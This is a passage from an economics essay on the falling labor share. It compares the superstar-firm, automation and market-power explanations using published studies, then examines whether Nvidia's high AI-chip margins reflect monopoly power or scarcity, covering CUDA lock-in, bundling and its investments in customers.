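In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) applied similar reasoning to wages. The most productive firms in an industry, which they call superstars, tend to spend a smaller share of their income on workers, partly because their low costs let them undercut rivals and still keep a wide margin. These firms also spread head-office pay over more sales.

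Suppose an industry has two firms that produce equal value added, which is revenue minus the cost of purchased materials and services. The more efficient firm pays 50% of its value added to workers and its rival pays 70%, so labor's share in the industry is 60%. Customers then switch to the more efficient firm until it produces 80% of the industry's value added. Labor's share in the industry falls to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70%, or 54%, although it hasn't changed at either firm.

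Tougher competition could cause such a switch. If the internet makes prices easier to compare, customers leave the expensive firm. The competition also lowers both firms' margins, which raises the share of value added that each pays to workers. If those shares rise to 52% and 72%, labor's share in the industry still falls, to 56%.

Whether labor's share falls depends on how unequal firms' productivity is. Economists often assume that productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are far more productive than the rest. Under that assumption, the two effects cancel exactly in Autor and colleagues' model, and labor's share falls only if productivity is even more skewed.

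### What the census data show

To test this account, Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which covers businesses of all sizes every five years. They split the change in payroll as a share of sales into the change at the average surviving firm, the effect of reallocation among surviving firms, and the effect of firms entering and leaving. The table gives the results in percentage points for 1982 to 2012, or for 1992 to 2012 in the last two sectors.

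| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Entry and exit | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Reallocation between firms lowered labor's share in every sector. In manufacturing, which has better data, payroll fell by 16 percentage points from about 41% of value added, and reallocation among surviving firms accounted for 13 of those points. Outside manufacturing, reallocation mostly offset a rise in labor's share at the average firm, so the total changed little. The measure for these sectors, payroll divided by sales, is crude, and national accounts show clearer declines.

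The word "reallocation" is also somewhat misleading. The method gives every surviving firm the same weight when it calculates the average. In an industry where one giant produces half the value added and 99 small firms produce the rest, the giant's labor share might drop from 50% to 40% while nothing else changes. Labor's share in the industry would fall by 5 points, but the unweighted average would fall by only 0.1. The method would attribute the other 4.9 points to reallocation, even though no customers had switched firms.

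Autor and colleagues also tried methods that give large firms more weight. Reallocation between firms still mattered a great deal, but declines in the labor share within the largest firms, which were associated with rising concentration, mattered too. A dominant firm raising its markup would produce that pattern. The census results are therefore strong evidence against a decline at the typical firm, but much weaker evidence that the largest firms didn't use market power.

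Other results support the superstar account. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and in patents per worker, which would be surprising if their leaders had simply stopped competing. These correlations are weak, however. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the four largest firms' share of sales and growth in value added per worker was about 0.13.

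Trends in Europe are similar, although its competition authorities have been tougher on large firms. In 12 of 14 European countries, industries where concentration rose more tended to have larger falls in labor's share between 2006 and 2011, though many of the estimates were imprecise. This makes it less likely that lax American enforcement was the main cause.

Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration explains about half of the fall in payroll's share of sales outside finance, or 0.97 of 1.86 percentage points. It explains only about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing, where the decline was largest. They describe these estimates as highly speculative.

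### How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

Defenders of high profits also argue that innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of it since 1948, while most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators' share was tiny.

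Nordhaus used totals for American business because nobody can observe the value of every invention. When productivity grows, the savings go either to buyers as lower prices or to firms as profits. From how prices and profits moved with productivity, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

For example, an innovation that saves $100 a year forever would earn its inventor $7 in the first year and about $2 in the seventh. If people discount future money at 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,110 today and the inventor's profits about $24, or roughly 2% as much.

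This estimate may not apply to AI, because it is an average that includes ideas nobody could own or charge for, and because it depends heavily on how fast rivals catch up. If the inventor in the example kept 30% at first and lost only 5% of the profit each year, their part would be 19%. The rapid fall in AI model prices suggests that rivals catch up with model developers quickly, but a postwar average can't show how quickly they will catch up with Nvidia or Microsoft.

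Even if an innovator kept only a very small share of the gains from its product, that wouldn't prove that prices are competitive. A business that gains $100 from a software subscription may still pay $20 more for it than it would if it could choose other suppliers.

### Profits from scarce capacity

Scarcity can make a seller very profitable even when the seller isn't holding back supply. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, factories can produce only 100,000 this year, and exactly 100,000 buyers would pay $30,000 or more for one. The price settles at about $30,000. Splitting the seller into two companies with 50,000 chips each wouldn't lower the price, because the number of chips would stay the same. If the government capped the price at $15,000, more people would want chips than could get them, and those who got them could resell them for $30,000. The cap would only transfer about $15,000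 of scarcity rent per chip from the seller to those buyers.

The high price also directs chips to the buyers who value them most and gives manufacturers a reason to build factories. Until those factories open, the extra $20,000 per chip counts as profit, so labor's share of income falls even if no one's pay is cut.

Scarcity and market power can be hard to tell apart, however, because firms choose how much capacity to build. A company that expects little competition may build less capacity than competing firms would have built together. Outsiders would see a shortage without knowing that market power had helped cause it. It is an open question whether this has contributed to supply limits at Nvidia and its manufacturers.

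### How AI could change competition among its users

AI may also affect competition in the industries that use it. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, for example to reorganize work and train staff. At first, adopting AI is worthwhile only for the more productive firms, which are also larger.

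When AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs further and gain customers, which increases concentration. Some smaller firms also start to use it and win customers back. The first effect is stronger when few firms use AI, and the second becomes stronger as AI spreads. In the model, the sales share of the largest tenth of firms rises until about 15% of firms use AI, and then falls. The pattern is similar when firms can improve AI with their own data, which gives large firms an extra advantage.

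Firooz and colleagues took some of the model's parameters from earlier research, assumed others, and chose five to match American data. Two of the figures they tried to match came from a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, in which about 18% of businesses used AI and those businesses employed about 32% of workers. The fitted model gives 15.2% and 33.8%. Since the adoption rate is already above 15%, Firooz and colleagues predict that concentration will fall as AI spreads further.

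The timing of that prediction is very uncertain. The model's adoption rate differs from the actual rate by about as much as the actual rate exceeds the turning point. Adoption is also hard to measure. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms used AI.

American job advertisements offer some support for the model. Firooz and colleagues used the share of advertisements asking for AI skills as a sign of AI use. In industries where this share grew by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018, the top listed firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, there was almost no relationship. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, so something other than AI could explain the change.

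In a 2023 OECD study, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli compared company data from 11 countries and found that large firms were more likely to use AI. AI users also tended to be more productive, but digital skills and infrastructure appeared to account for much of their advantage. This supports the idea that AI spreads first among firms that are already strong. It also suggests that cheap AI alone may not be enough for small firms to catch up.

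Markups do not necessarily fall when concentration does. Firms that save money with AI may pass on only part of the savings, so prices can fall while markups rise. In the model, the average markup keeps rising as AI gets cheaper. If AI instead spreads because it becomes easier to adopt, the average markup rises at first but later falls, as smaller firms with lower markups gain customers. In the job-advertisement data, greater AI use was associated with higher markups in both periods. Firooz and colleagues take this as a sign that AI spread mainly because it got cheaper.

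The model's results are therefore more encouraging for small businesses and consumers than for workers concerned about their share of income. The model also can't show whether AI suppliers have too much market power. In the model, new suppliers can enter freely until profits cover only the cost of entry, which poorly describes the market for advanced chips.

### When winners become entrenched

A company can win its market by being better and later keep it by blocking rivals. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and some of their evidence points to it. In 2000, 66% of the 500 largest listed American firms by sales had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015, 82% had. Concentration also rose more in industries where patents took longer to attract citations, a sign that knowledge was spreading more slowly from leaders to rivals. This could be because leaders kept improving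 faster than everyone else, or because they became better at protecting what they had.

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, studied when governments should step in. In their model, a new technology attracts many small firms with high costs. Occasionally, one finds a way to produce cheaply and becomes large. Most of the others eventually leave the market, and a few large firms remain. In the American car industry, firms entered in large numbers for about two decades before such a shakeout.

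When large firms have much lower costs than small ones, small firms enter mainly for the chance to become large. They will accept losses for years if the eventual profits are high enough. Beraja and Buera show that the resulting concentration isn't always excessive, because each additional firm has fixed costs that may exceed its benefit to customers. When concentration is excessive, the government can wait until the industry has concentrated and then subsidize small firms. The promise of subsidies also affects firms' earlier decisions about whether to enter, because those decisions depend on future profits.

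Beraja and Buera argue that this approach suits most digital and AI industries. Using data on firms funded by venture capital in 155 industries, they found that the number of active firms had peaked only recently in almost all of them. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th percentile. For carmakers, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. The comparison is rough because it measures digital firms by broad employment bands and carmakers by cars sold.

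The case for waiting also depends on what large firms can do to their rivals. If they can only collude, the government can wait until the industry has concentrated and then break up the cartel. But if the first successful firm can cheaply drive out smaller ones, competition ends as soon as that firm becomes large. Without effective antitrust enforcement, the government must commit to supporting small firms from that point. A credible threat to do so could be enough, because the leader would have no reason to spend money blocking firms that the government would rescue.

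Even without such blocking, the government has a credibility problem. It may need to promise generous subsidies to encourage early entry, and then be tempted to pay less once firms have entered. If firms expect this, the government has to start paying subsidies earlier.

Waiting is therefore easier to justify for AI models, where new developers have repeatedly caught up with the leaders, than for markets with an established leader. Beraja and Buera note that Windows had about 90% of the market for personal computer operating systems only a decade after that market emerged. For a company that dominant, whether customers can now leave matters more than the efficiency that first attracted them.

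## The view that automation explains it, and what would tell the three views apart

Automation can lower workers' share of income even when every market is competitive. If automation is the main cause of the decline, more competition among Nvidia, Microsoft and the cloud companies, which sell the tools for it, wouldn't reverse the decline. Competition could even speed it up, since employers would replace more people if the tools were cheaper.

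### Tasks that move from people to machines

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give an influential version of this view in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation takes tasks away from people, which they call the displacement effect. New kinds of work for people raise labor's share again, which they call the reinstatement effect.

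Suppose making a product takes ten tasks that cost the same, and people do seven of them. Without pure profits, labor's share is 70%. If firms automate one more task, it falls to 60%. If people then take on a new task of equal cost, such as checking the machines' work, they do seven tasks out of eleven, and labor's share rises to 64%.

Automation can raise or lower pay. With labor's share down from 70% to 60%, total pay falls unless output grows by at least a sixth. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces saves too little to raise output much, so workers lose, but one that does the task at a tiny fraction of the cost may raise output enough for pay to rise.

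Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that US employment grew more slowly in recent decades because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks created less work for them and productivity grew more slowly. They inferred this from industry data without observing the tasks. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a research review by Grossman and Oberfield (2022), warns that most technical improvements are not directly recorded, so economists tend to treat them as a residual, the part of a change that measured factors don't explain. Economists using this method can therefore attribute the effects of market power to technology, and those estimating markups can make the reverse error.

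Robots are easier to observe. Grossman and Oberfield cite evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo that firms and industries with robots tend to need less labor per unit of output. But other researchers found that firms with robots became productive enough to win more customers, which offset the effect on their own demand for labor. Some of the lost jobs may therefore have been at competitors that bought no robots.

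### Cheaper capital and the elasticity of substitution

Firms may also use more machinery because its price falls. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) assembled corporate accounts from 59 countries and found that labor's share of corporate value added had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide since 1975. Over the same period, investment goods such as machines and computers became about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods.

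Whether cheaper capital lowers labor's share depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. If σ is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more capital per worker, so their spending on capital grows relative to wages and labor's share falls. If σ is 0.75, they use only 0.75% more, so their spending on capital shrinks relative to wages and labor's share rises. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same.

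In a competitive economy without pure profits, the standard model gives:

new capital share = old capital share × (new cost of capital ÷ old cost of capital)^(1−σ)

The cost of capital here means the cost of using it for a year, relative to the price of what firms sell. Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and its cost falls by a quarter. With σ at 1.25, capital's share rises to 37.6% and labor's falls from 65% to 62.4%, about half of the worldwide decline. With σ at 0.75, labor's share would instead rise to 67.4%.

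Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ by comparing countries. Labor's share had fallen further where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, which implied a σ of about 1.25. They concluded that cheaper capital explained roughly half of the decline in labor's share, and this estimate hardly changed when they allowed for rising markups.

The breadth of the decline also favors a technological cause. *Trends in Factor Shares*, a later summary by Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), reports that labor's share fell in seven of the eight largest economies, including China, and throughout Scandinavia, where unions have been strong. But the worldwide decline is disputed. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton found that labor's share was fairly stable in major economies other than the United States once they removed housing and self-employment from the corporate figures.

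The estimate of σ is the weakest part of this account. Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most other estimates are below 1, and Glover and Short (2019) found a value near or below 1. According to Grossman and Oberfield, the link between investment prices and labor's share disappeared when Glover and Short selected the data differently or accounted for interest rates. Investment goods also got cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, but labor's share stayed stable.

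By 2018, Karabarbounis and Neiman themselves gave markups and profits an important role, because capital's share had not risen as much as it would have if machines had simply replaced workers. Barkai's estimates of pure profit create the same difficulty for the automation view.

The cause of the fall in labor's share matters for living standards. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, cheaper capital that lowers labor's share makes the average household much better off, while higher markups that lower it by the same amount make that household modestly worse off. But the model has only one representative household, so it can't show what happens to people who live on wages and own no stock.

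### Automation that looks like market power

Automation can lower labor's share even if σ is below 1. A better drill helps a worker do the same task, so when drills get cheaper, the firm may spend less on them relative to wages. But if a robot takes over the drilling, the firm no longer pays anyone a wage for that task. Studies that find a low σ are therefore evidence against the cheap-capital account but not against the task model.

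In *Not a Typical Firm* (2021), Hubmer and Restrepo use this distinction to reinterpret the evidence on superstar firms. Autor and colleagues had found that labor's share fell little, or even rose, at the typical firm. That seemed to count against automation as the explanation, because automation might be expected to affect all firms.

In Hubmer and Restrepo's model, automating a task has a fixed cost, so it pays only for large firms. When capital gets cheaper, those firms automate more tasks, cut their costs and gain customers. The typical firm keeps its old methods, and its labor share rises because its machines cost less and can't replace its staff. Sales become more concentrated and labor's share falls overall, although no firm's markup has changed.

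Actual adoption of automation is very uneven. In France, the 1% of manufacturing firms that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015 produced over 20% of manufacturing value added. In *Capital Intensity and Firm Dynamics*, Desazars (2026) builds a similar model, in which firms that can switch most cheaply to capital-intensive methods gain market share as capital gets cheaper.

Hubmer and Restrepo then allowed markups to vary and divided the decline in the US labor share from 1982 to 2012 between two causes. Replacing labor with capital explained over 90% of the decline in manufacturing. In retail and other sectors, tougher competition and the shift of sales toward large, high-markup firms explained up to 60%. In a revised abstract, they say more cautiously that this shift played "some role" outside manufacturing.

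They also found that the largest listed firms' output had become much less responsive to variable inputs such as labor and materials, which means that θ in the markup formula fell. If they are right, estimates that hold θ constant overstate the rise in those firms' markups, as critics of De Loecker and colleagues suspected.

Wages and output can help distinguish causes that affect labor's share in the same way. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, worked out what four possible causes should do to the economy after four years, and looked for those patterns in American data from 1983 to 2018. A blank means that they made no assumption:

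| Cause | Output | Wages | Hours worked | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More automation | Up | Down | Down | |
| Higher markups | Down | Down | | Up |
| Weaker bargaining power of workers | Up | Down | Up | |
| Cheaper capital goods | Up | Up | | Up |

They found that automation was the main cause of the fall in labor's share, followed by rising markups, which became more important after the 2008 financial crisis. Cheaper capital goods had, if anything, raised labor's share, which implies a σ below 1 and contradicts Karabarbounis and Neiman.

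This is the best direct comparison of the explanations, but its labels depend on the theory behind them. Anything else that raises output while lowering wages and hours, as moving factory work abroad might, would be counted as automation. The model also assumes that automation lowers wages. In the task model, a sufficiently productive machine can raise them, and such cases would not be counted as automation.

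### Data centers in place of other investment

The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI could also hurt workers without doing anyone's job. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he says that spending on data centers displaces investment that would have employed far more people. He expects this to slow wage growth and possibly reduce real wages, but not to cause mass unemployment.

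Krugman (2026) explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* that, because the supply of savings is limited, a surge in borrowing by one industry raises interest rates for all the others when unemployment is low. High rates discourage building houses more than building data centers, because AI chips lose their value quickly and interest is a smaller part of their cost. Data centers also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips. Since the start of 2023, investment in information technology has risen as a share of GDP while other business investment has fallen. In the technology boom of the 1990s both rose, mostly because foreign investors supplied much of the money.

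*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) estimates the effect on jobs using figures from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. A typical campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, by common estimates, employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would in other uses.

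Krugman was more skeptical in June 2026 about large harm to workers, but changed his position after seeing how large the spending was. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) recounts how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, also changed his mind, dismissing workers' fears of machinery in 1819 and accepting them in 1821.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but ten million is probably too high. Housing is among the investments Krugman says AI is displacing most, and a finished house employs almost nobody. The $10 trillion is also total spending over several years, and much of it will go on chips that wear out or become obsolete before 2032, so the stock of capital in use will be smaller. And part of a data center's price is its suppliers' profit, which uses no labor or materials and which their shareholders can invest elsewhere.

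Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, so buying it creates little work in the United States. According to figures compiled by the economist Joseph Politano and cited by Roytburg, net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026.

None of this depends on weak competition. If ten equally matched companies were building the data centers, they would still compete with home builders for savings and with factories for electricity.

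### A decline that began before generative AI

Most of the decline in labor's share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The official share for nonfarm businesses began to drop around 2000 and had fallen to about 56% by 2013, according to Grossman and Oberfield. It recovered to about 58% by 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and has since fallen below 53%.

Generative AI is too recent to have caused the long decline, and so are Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and the shortage of AI computing. Any explanation of the decline before 2020 has to rely on older automation, or on market power and superior firms across the wider economy.

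Those explanations don't fit the timing well either. The markups estimated by De Loecker and colleagues rose from 1980, and investment goods began getting cheaper more quickly in the early 1980s, but labor's share of gross income in the United States stayed fairly stable until 2000. Something else may have held it up for two decades, or neither change may have affected it as much as supporters of these explanations believe.

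Part of the decline may also come from accounting. The government used to treat spending on software and other intellectual property as an ordinary business expense and now counts it as investment. This adds to measured income but not to wages, so labor's share falls, and it falls further as firms spend more on software. Grossman and Oberfield cite a study by Dongya Koh and colleagues in which the share calculated under the old rules was low but still within the past century's range. That would leave less of the decline for the three views to explain.

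The recent drop is harder to attribute. Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins came from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. In Daco's view, AI had only increased concentration as of September 2026. In the 1990s a few leading companies also gained first, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

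Studies of workers support the same conclusion. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout 2026), a review for a research center skeptical of regulation, found little evidence that AI had reduced jobs or wages across the economy through 2024 and 2025. One study it cites linked surveys about ChatGPT to Danish administrative records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. The clearest losses were among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

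This weakens the claim that AI had replaced enough labor by 2025 to move national figures. It doesn't settle what happened in 2026, when the models were much more capable. It doesn't count against Krugman's argument either, because data centers can draw investment away from other industries before anyone uses the AI they run.

### What each view predicts

The three views differ more in what they imply about particular markets than in what they imply about labor's share:

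| | Market power | Better products or scarce capacity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Stay well above cost, even after supply catches up, though they may fall if costs do | Fall relative to quality as products improve; if capacity is scarce, stay high until it grows | Fall as machines make production cheaper |
| Profit rates | High for as long as rivals can't get in | High at first, then lower as rivals catch up or shortages end | Normal, although total profits grow with the amount of capital |
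| Investment | Low relative to profits, because the firm limits output | High, as firms expand to meet demand | High, with more capital per worker |
| Entry | Rare despite high profits | Attracted by high profits, and successful if entrants can match the leader | Open, but harder for small firms if automation has large fixed costs |
| Pay inside the dominant firms | High if staff share in the profits; below what they add to revenue if the firm has power over them | High, as firms compete for productive people | High for people whose skills the machines need, lower for those they replace |
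| Pay elsewhere | Lower, because firms across the economy produce less and hire fewer people | Little direct loss, and some gain in purchasing power from better or cheaper products | Lower for displaced workers; higher for others if productivity rises enough |

Several of these predictions overlap. A monopoly and a shortage both produce high prices and profits until new capacity opens. Even after that, high profits could last for years because a firm's product is better or because its customers can't leave.

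The investment boom is consistent with both the scarcity and automation views, so it doesn't help us choose between them. It is evidence against the simplest version of the market-power view for the cloud companies, which predicts that they would hold back capacity, because they are building as fast as they can. But a dominant firm may also build a lot to keep rivals out, and the cloud companies' spending isn't evidence about competition among the chip designers who sell to them.

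High salaries at a dominant firm are consistent with all three views. The firm may still be using its power over workers to underpay them, since an engineer who earns $400,000 may add $600,000 to its revenue. Low pay in the rest of the economy is consistent with both market power and automation. Output could distinguish between the two, because higher markups reduce it and automation usually raises it, but both can occur in the same economy.

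One cause can also produce another. Grossman and Oberfield give the example of cheaper information technology, which both leads large firms to replace workers and strengthens those firms' market power. A study of automation and a study of concentration would then each count the same fall in labor's share. This is one reason the published explanations together account for the decline several times over, and why the percentages that different studies assign to each cause can't be added up.

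## Whether Nvidia's margins come from monopoly or from scarcity

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and customers want more of those chips than its suppliers can produce. Its profits could therefore come from market power, from scarcity, or from both.

In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%. Operating income, the profit left after research and other running costs, was $77.5 billion.

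### What the margin means in dollars

With a gross margin of 74.8%, direct costs take up 25.2% of revenue, or about $29.2 billion. Nvidia's customers therefore paid almost four times the direct cost of what they bought. The table compares the actual quarter with a hypothetical one in which Nvidia sold the same products at a 50% margin, in rounded billions of dollars:

| | Actual margin of 74.8% | Hypothetical margin of 50% |
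|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 58.4 |
| Direct cost | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Operating expenses, including research | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 20.0 |

At a 50% margin, Nvidia's customers would have saved about $57 billion in three months, and Nvidia would still have earned $20 billion. The 50% is only an illustration, because nobody knows what Nvidia's margin would be in a more competitive market.

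A price of four times direct cost is not the same as a markup of 4, and it doesn't show how much of the price is excess profit. Research accounts for a small part of the gap between price and direct cost. All of Nvidia's operating expenses came to 8% of revenue, and even with these included, revenue was three times its costs. Nvidia also did the research behind today's chips in earlier years, when it spent less. Some of the profit rewards investors for the risk that the research would fail, though the accounts can't show how much.

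Limited capacity matters more. While chips are scarce, the true cost of selling one includes what another buyer would have paid for it, so the ratio of price to cost could be close to 1, compared with a markup of 4 based on the accounts. In the short run, a price cut would move $57 billion from Nvidia to its customers without increasing the supply of computing power.

### Who would get the savings

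Most of the savings would first reach other large technology firms. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said $49 billion of the previous quarter's revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds. That was about half of the total, so hyperscalers would have received roughly $29 billion of the $57 billion in savings. Much of the rest would have gone to AI startups and to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, including to hyperscalers.

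Consumers and workers would gain only if these companies passed the savings on. They have little reason to do so now, because they can already rent out all the Nvidia chips they have.

Nvidia's profits also explain only a limited part of the recent fall in labor's share of income. Its quarterly operating income rose $41.5 billion from a year earlier, or $166 billion at an annual rate, which is about 0.5% of US gross domestic income. That increase lowered labor's share by about a quarter of a percentage point if it came on top of everyone else's income, or by half a point if it came entirely out of wages. Labor's share fell by 1.8 points over roughly the same year. Nvidia's direct effect may be smaller than these estimates, since some of its profit may count as income in other countries.

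### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Critics of Nvidia most often point to CUDA, the software platform that developers use to write programs for its chips. CUDA is free, but programs written for it don't run directly on other companies' chips. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a critical report by the Dutch research group SOMO, argues that this can keep developers with Nvidia even when rival chips improve. It notes that France's competition authority has also warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA.

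The cost of switching from Nvidia matters less to large customers. A company that has to spend $50 million rewriting its software for another chip would recover that cost on a $5 billion order if the rival's chips were 1% cheaper, but on a $100 million order they would have to be 50% cheaper.

This fits what customers have done. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Amazon designs one called Trainium, and OpenAI is developing a chip called Jalapeño. Nvidia describes the rest of its market as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

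Nvidia responds that customers choose its platform because it is flexible. They can use the same system to prepare data and to train and run any kind of model, in any cloud. A company that doesn't know what kind of AI it will run in five years may prefer a flexible chip even if a specialized one is cheaper today.

Both sides could be right, since software that many people know is useful to developers and also an obstacle for rivals. One way to measure the lock-in would be to compare what Nvidia charges customers who could leave with what it charges those who couldn't, but Nvidia doesn't publish its margins by customer.

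### Chips and networking sold together

An AI data center needs fast connections between thousands of chips. Nvidia agreed in 2019 to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, which made equipment for these connections. According to SOMO, Nvidia's networking business brought in more than $31 billion in the 2026 fiscal year.

Nvidia now designs its chips, networking and server racks to work together, so it receives a larger share of what a data center costs. By its own figures, it could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity with its Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion with Blackwell, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August 2026. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the total cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion.

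In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, Jackson and Hogg (2025) warn that firms with market power may bundle products in ways that disadvantage competitors. For example, if a chip cost $30,000 alone and $32,000 with networking equipment, another networking company would have to charge less than $2,000 to win a customer who needed the chip, even if nobody could make the equipment that cheaply. To know whether Nvidia does anything like this, outsiders would need its prices for chips and networking equipment bought separately and together.

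Nvidia's defense is that designing the parts together makes them work much better. It says Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the best Blackwell system. If even a small part of that improvement carries over to customers' own work, the price of a given amount of AI output is falling steeply while the price of a data center rises. Huang also said that customers can still mix and match. Nvidia sells NVLink Fusion, a connection technology that lets other companies' custom chips work in its systems.

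That is a reasonable defense of an integrated product, but it doesn't rule out harmful bundling. A company can sell a package that is better than its separate parts and still price it to exclude rivals.

### Deciding who gets scarce chips

When there aren't enough chips, Nvidia's choice of customers can affect which AI companies succeed. Jing, a lawyer who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's AI inquiry, points out that Nvidia owns stakes in some of the developers that need its chips. It could therefore profit by serving them before their competitors. Jing adds that no public evidence suggests it has done so.

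Scarcity reduces what a supplier loses by favoring some customers over others. Turning a customer away normally means losing a sale, but during a shortage the supplier can sell the same chips to the next company in line at the same price.

This also makes favoritism harder to challenge in court. American law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. Jing explains that, since the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*, a plaintiff has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no plausible reason except to harm competitors. If Nvidia can sell every chip anyway, it gives up no profitable business by refusing one buyer.

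Nvidia calls itself a neutral partner to neoclouds and government-backed projects, and notes that it doesn't own a cloud. It also has a commercial reason to treat customers fairly, because a large buyer that can't get enough chips, or suspects that Nvidia favors its competitors, has more reason to design its own.

### Investing in customers

Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds for 241 companies between 2021 and 2025, by SOMO's count. In August 2026, Nvidia said it had invested nearly $50 billion in the developers of the most advanced AI models. It also guarantees some of its customers' obligations. For example, it promises some neoclouds a minimum income from part of their capacity, which helps them borrow to build data centers. In return, it gets a share of what they earn above that minimum.

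One objection is that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If a developer uses Nvidia's investment to buy Nvidia's chips, the money comes back as revenue and demand looks stronger than it is. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but said that the developers' own customers were real and growing fast, and that other customers could use the chips if a developer failed.

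So far, this can explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue in the first three quarters of the 2027 fiscal year was about $294 billion. Even if developers had spent the entire $50 billion on its chips during those nine months, that would be about a sixth of the total. The share is likely to grow, because Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports financially.

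These investments could also hide discounts. Suppose Nvidia sells a developer $10 billion of chips and pays $2 billion for shares in the developer that are worth only $1 billion. The developer has in effect paid $9 billion for the chips, but Nvidia still reports $10 billion in revenue and a higher margin than it earned. Nvidia could use such discounts to compete for customers who might otherwise leave, while keeping prices the same for everyone else. If the shares are worth what Nvidia paid, there is no discount.

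The shares may well have been worth what Nvidia paid for them. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that first-quarter net income was $58.3 billion, which exceeded operating income of $53.5 billion even though net income is after tax. Gains on investments are the most likely reason.

The greater concern for competition is that Nvidia's financial support could keep customers from turning to rivals. A planned campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, will host only Nvidia's systems, and OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts of its capacity. Nvidia secured the site with SoftBank's energy business and says the site could support several generations of equipment over 20 years. But Nvidia's money has not stopped OpenAI from designing its own chip, and it may help developers build data centers they couldn't otherwise afford.

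Nvidia also has deals with actual and potential competitors. It invested $5 billion in Intel in 2025. In December 2025, it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose chips run trained AI models quickly, and hired Groq's founder and other key employees. SOMO reports that Nvidia valued the deal at about $17 billion in its accounts, although investors had recently valued all of Groq at $6.9 billion. Nvidia now sells systems that use Groq's technology.

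### The case for scarcity

A company that uses market power to raise prices usually does so by holding back supply. Nvidia seems to be increasing supply instead. It has arranged with suppliers, including Amkor and Ibiden, to expand manufacturing, and it had $32 billion of inventory in August as it prepared to launch Vera Rubin.

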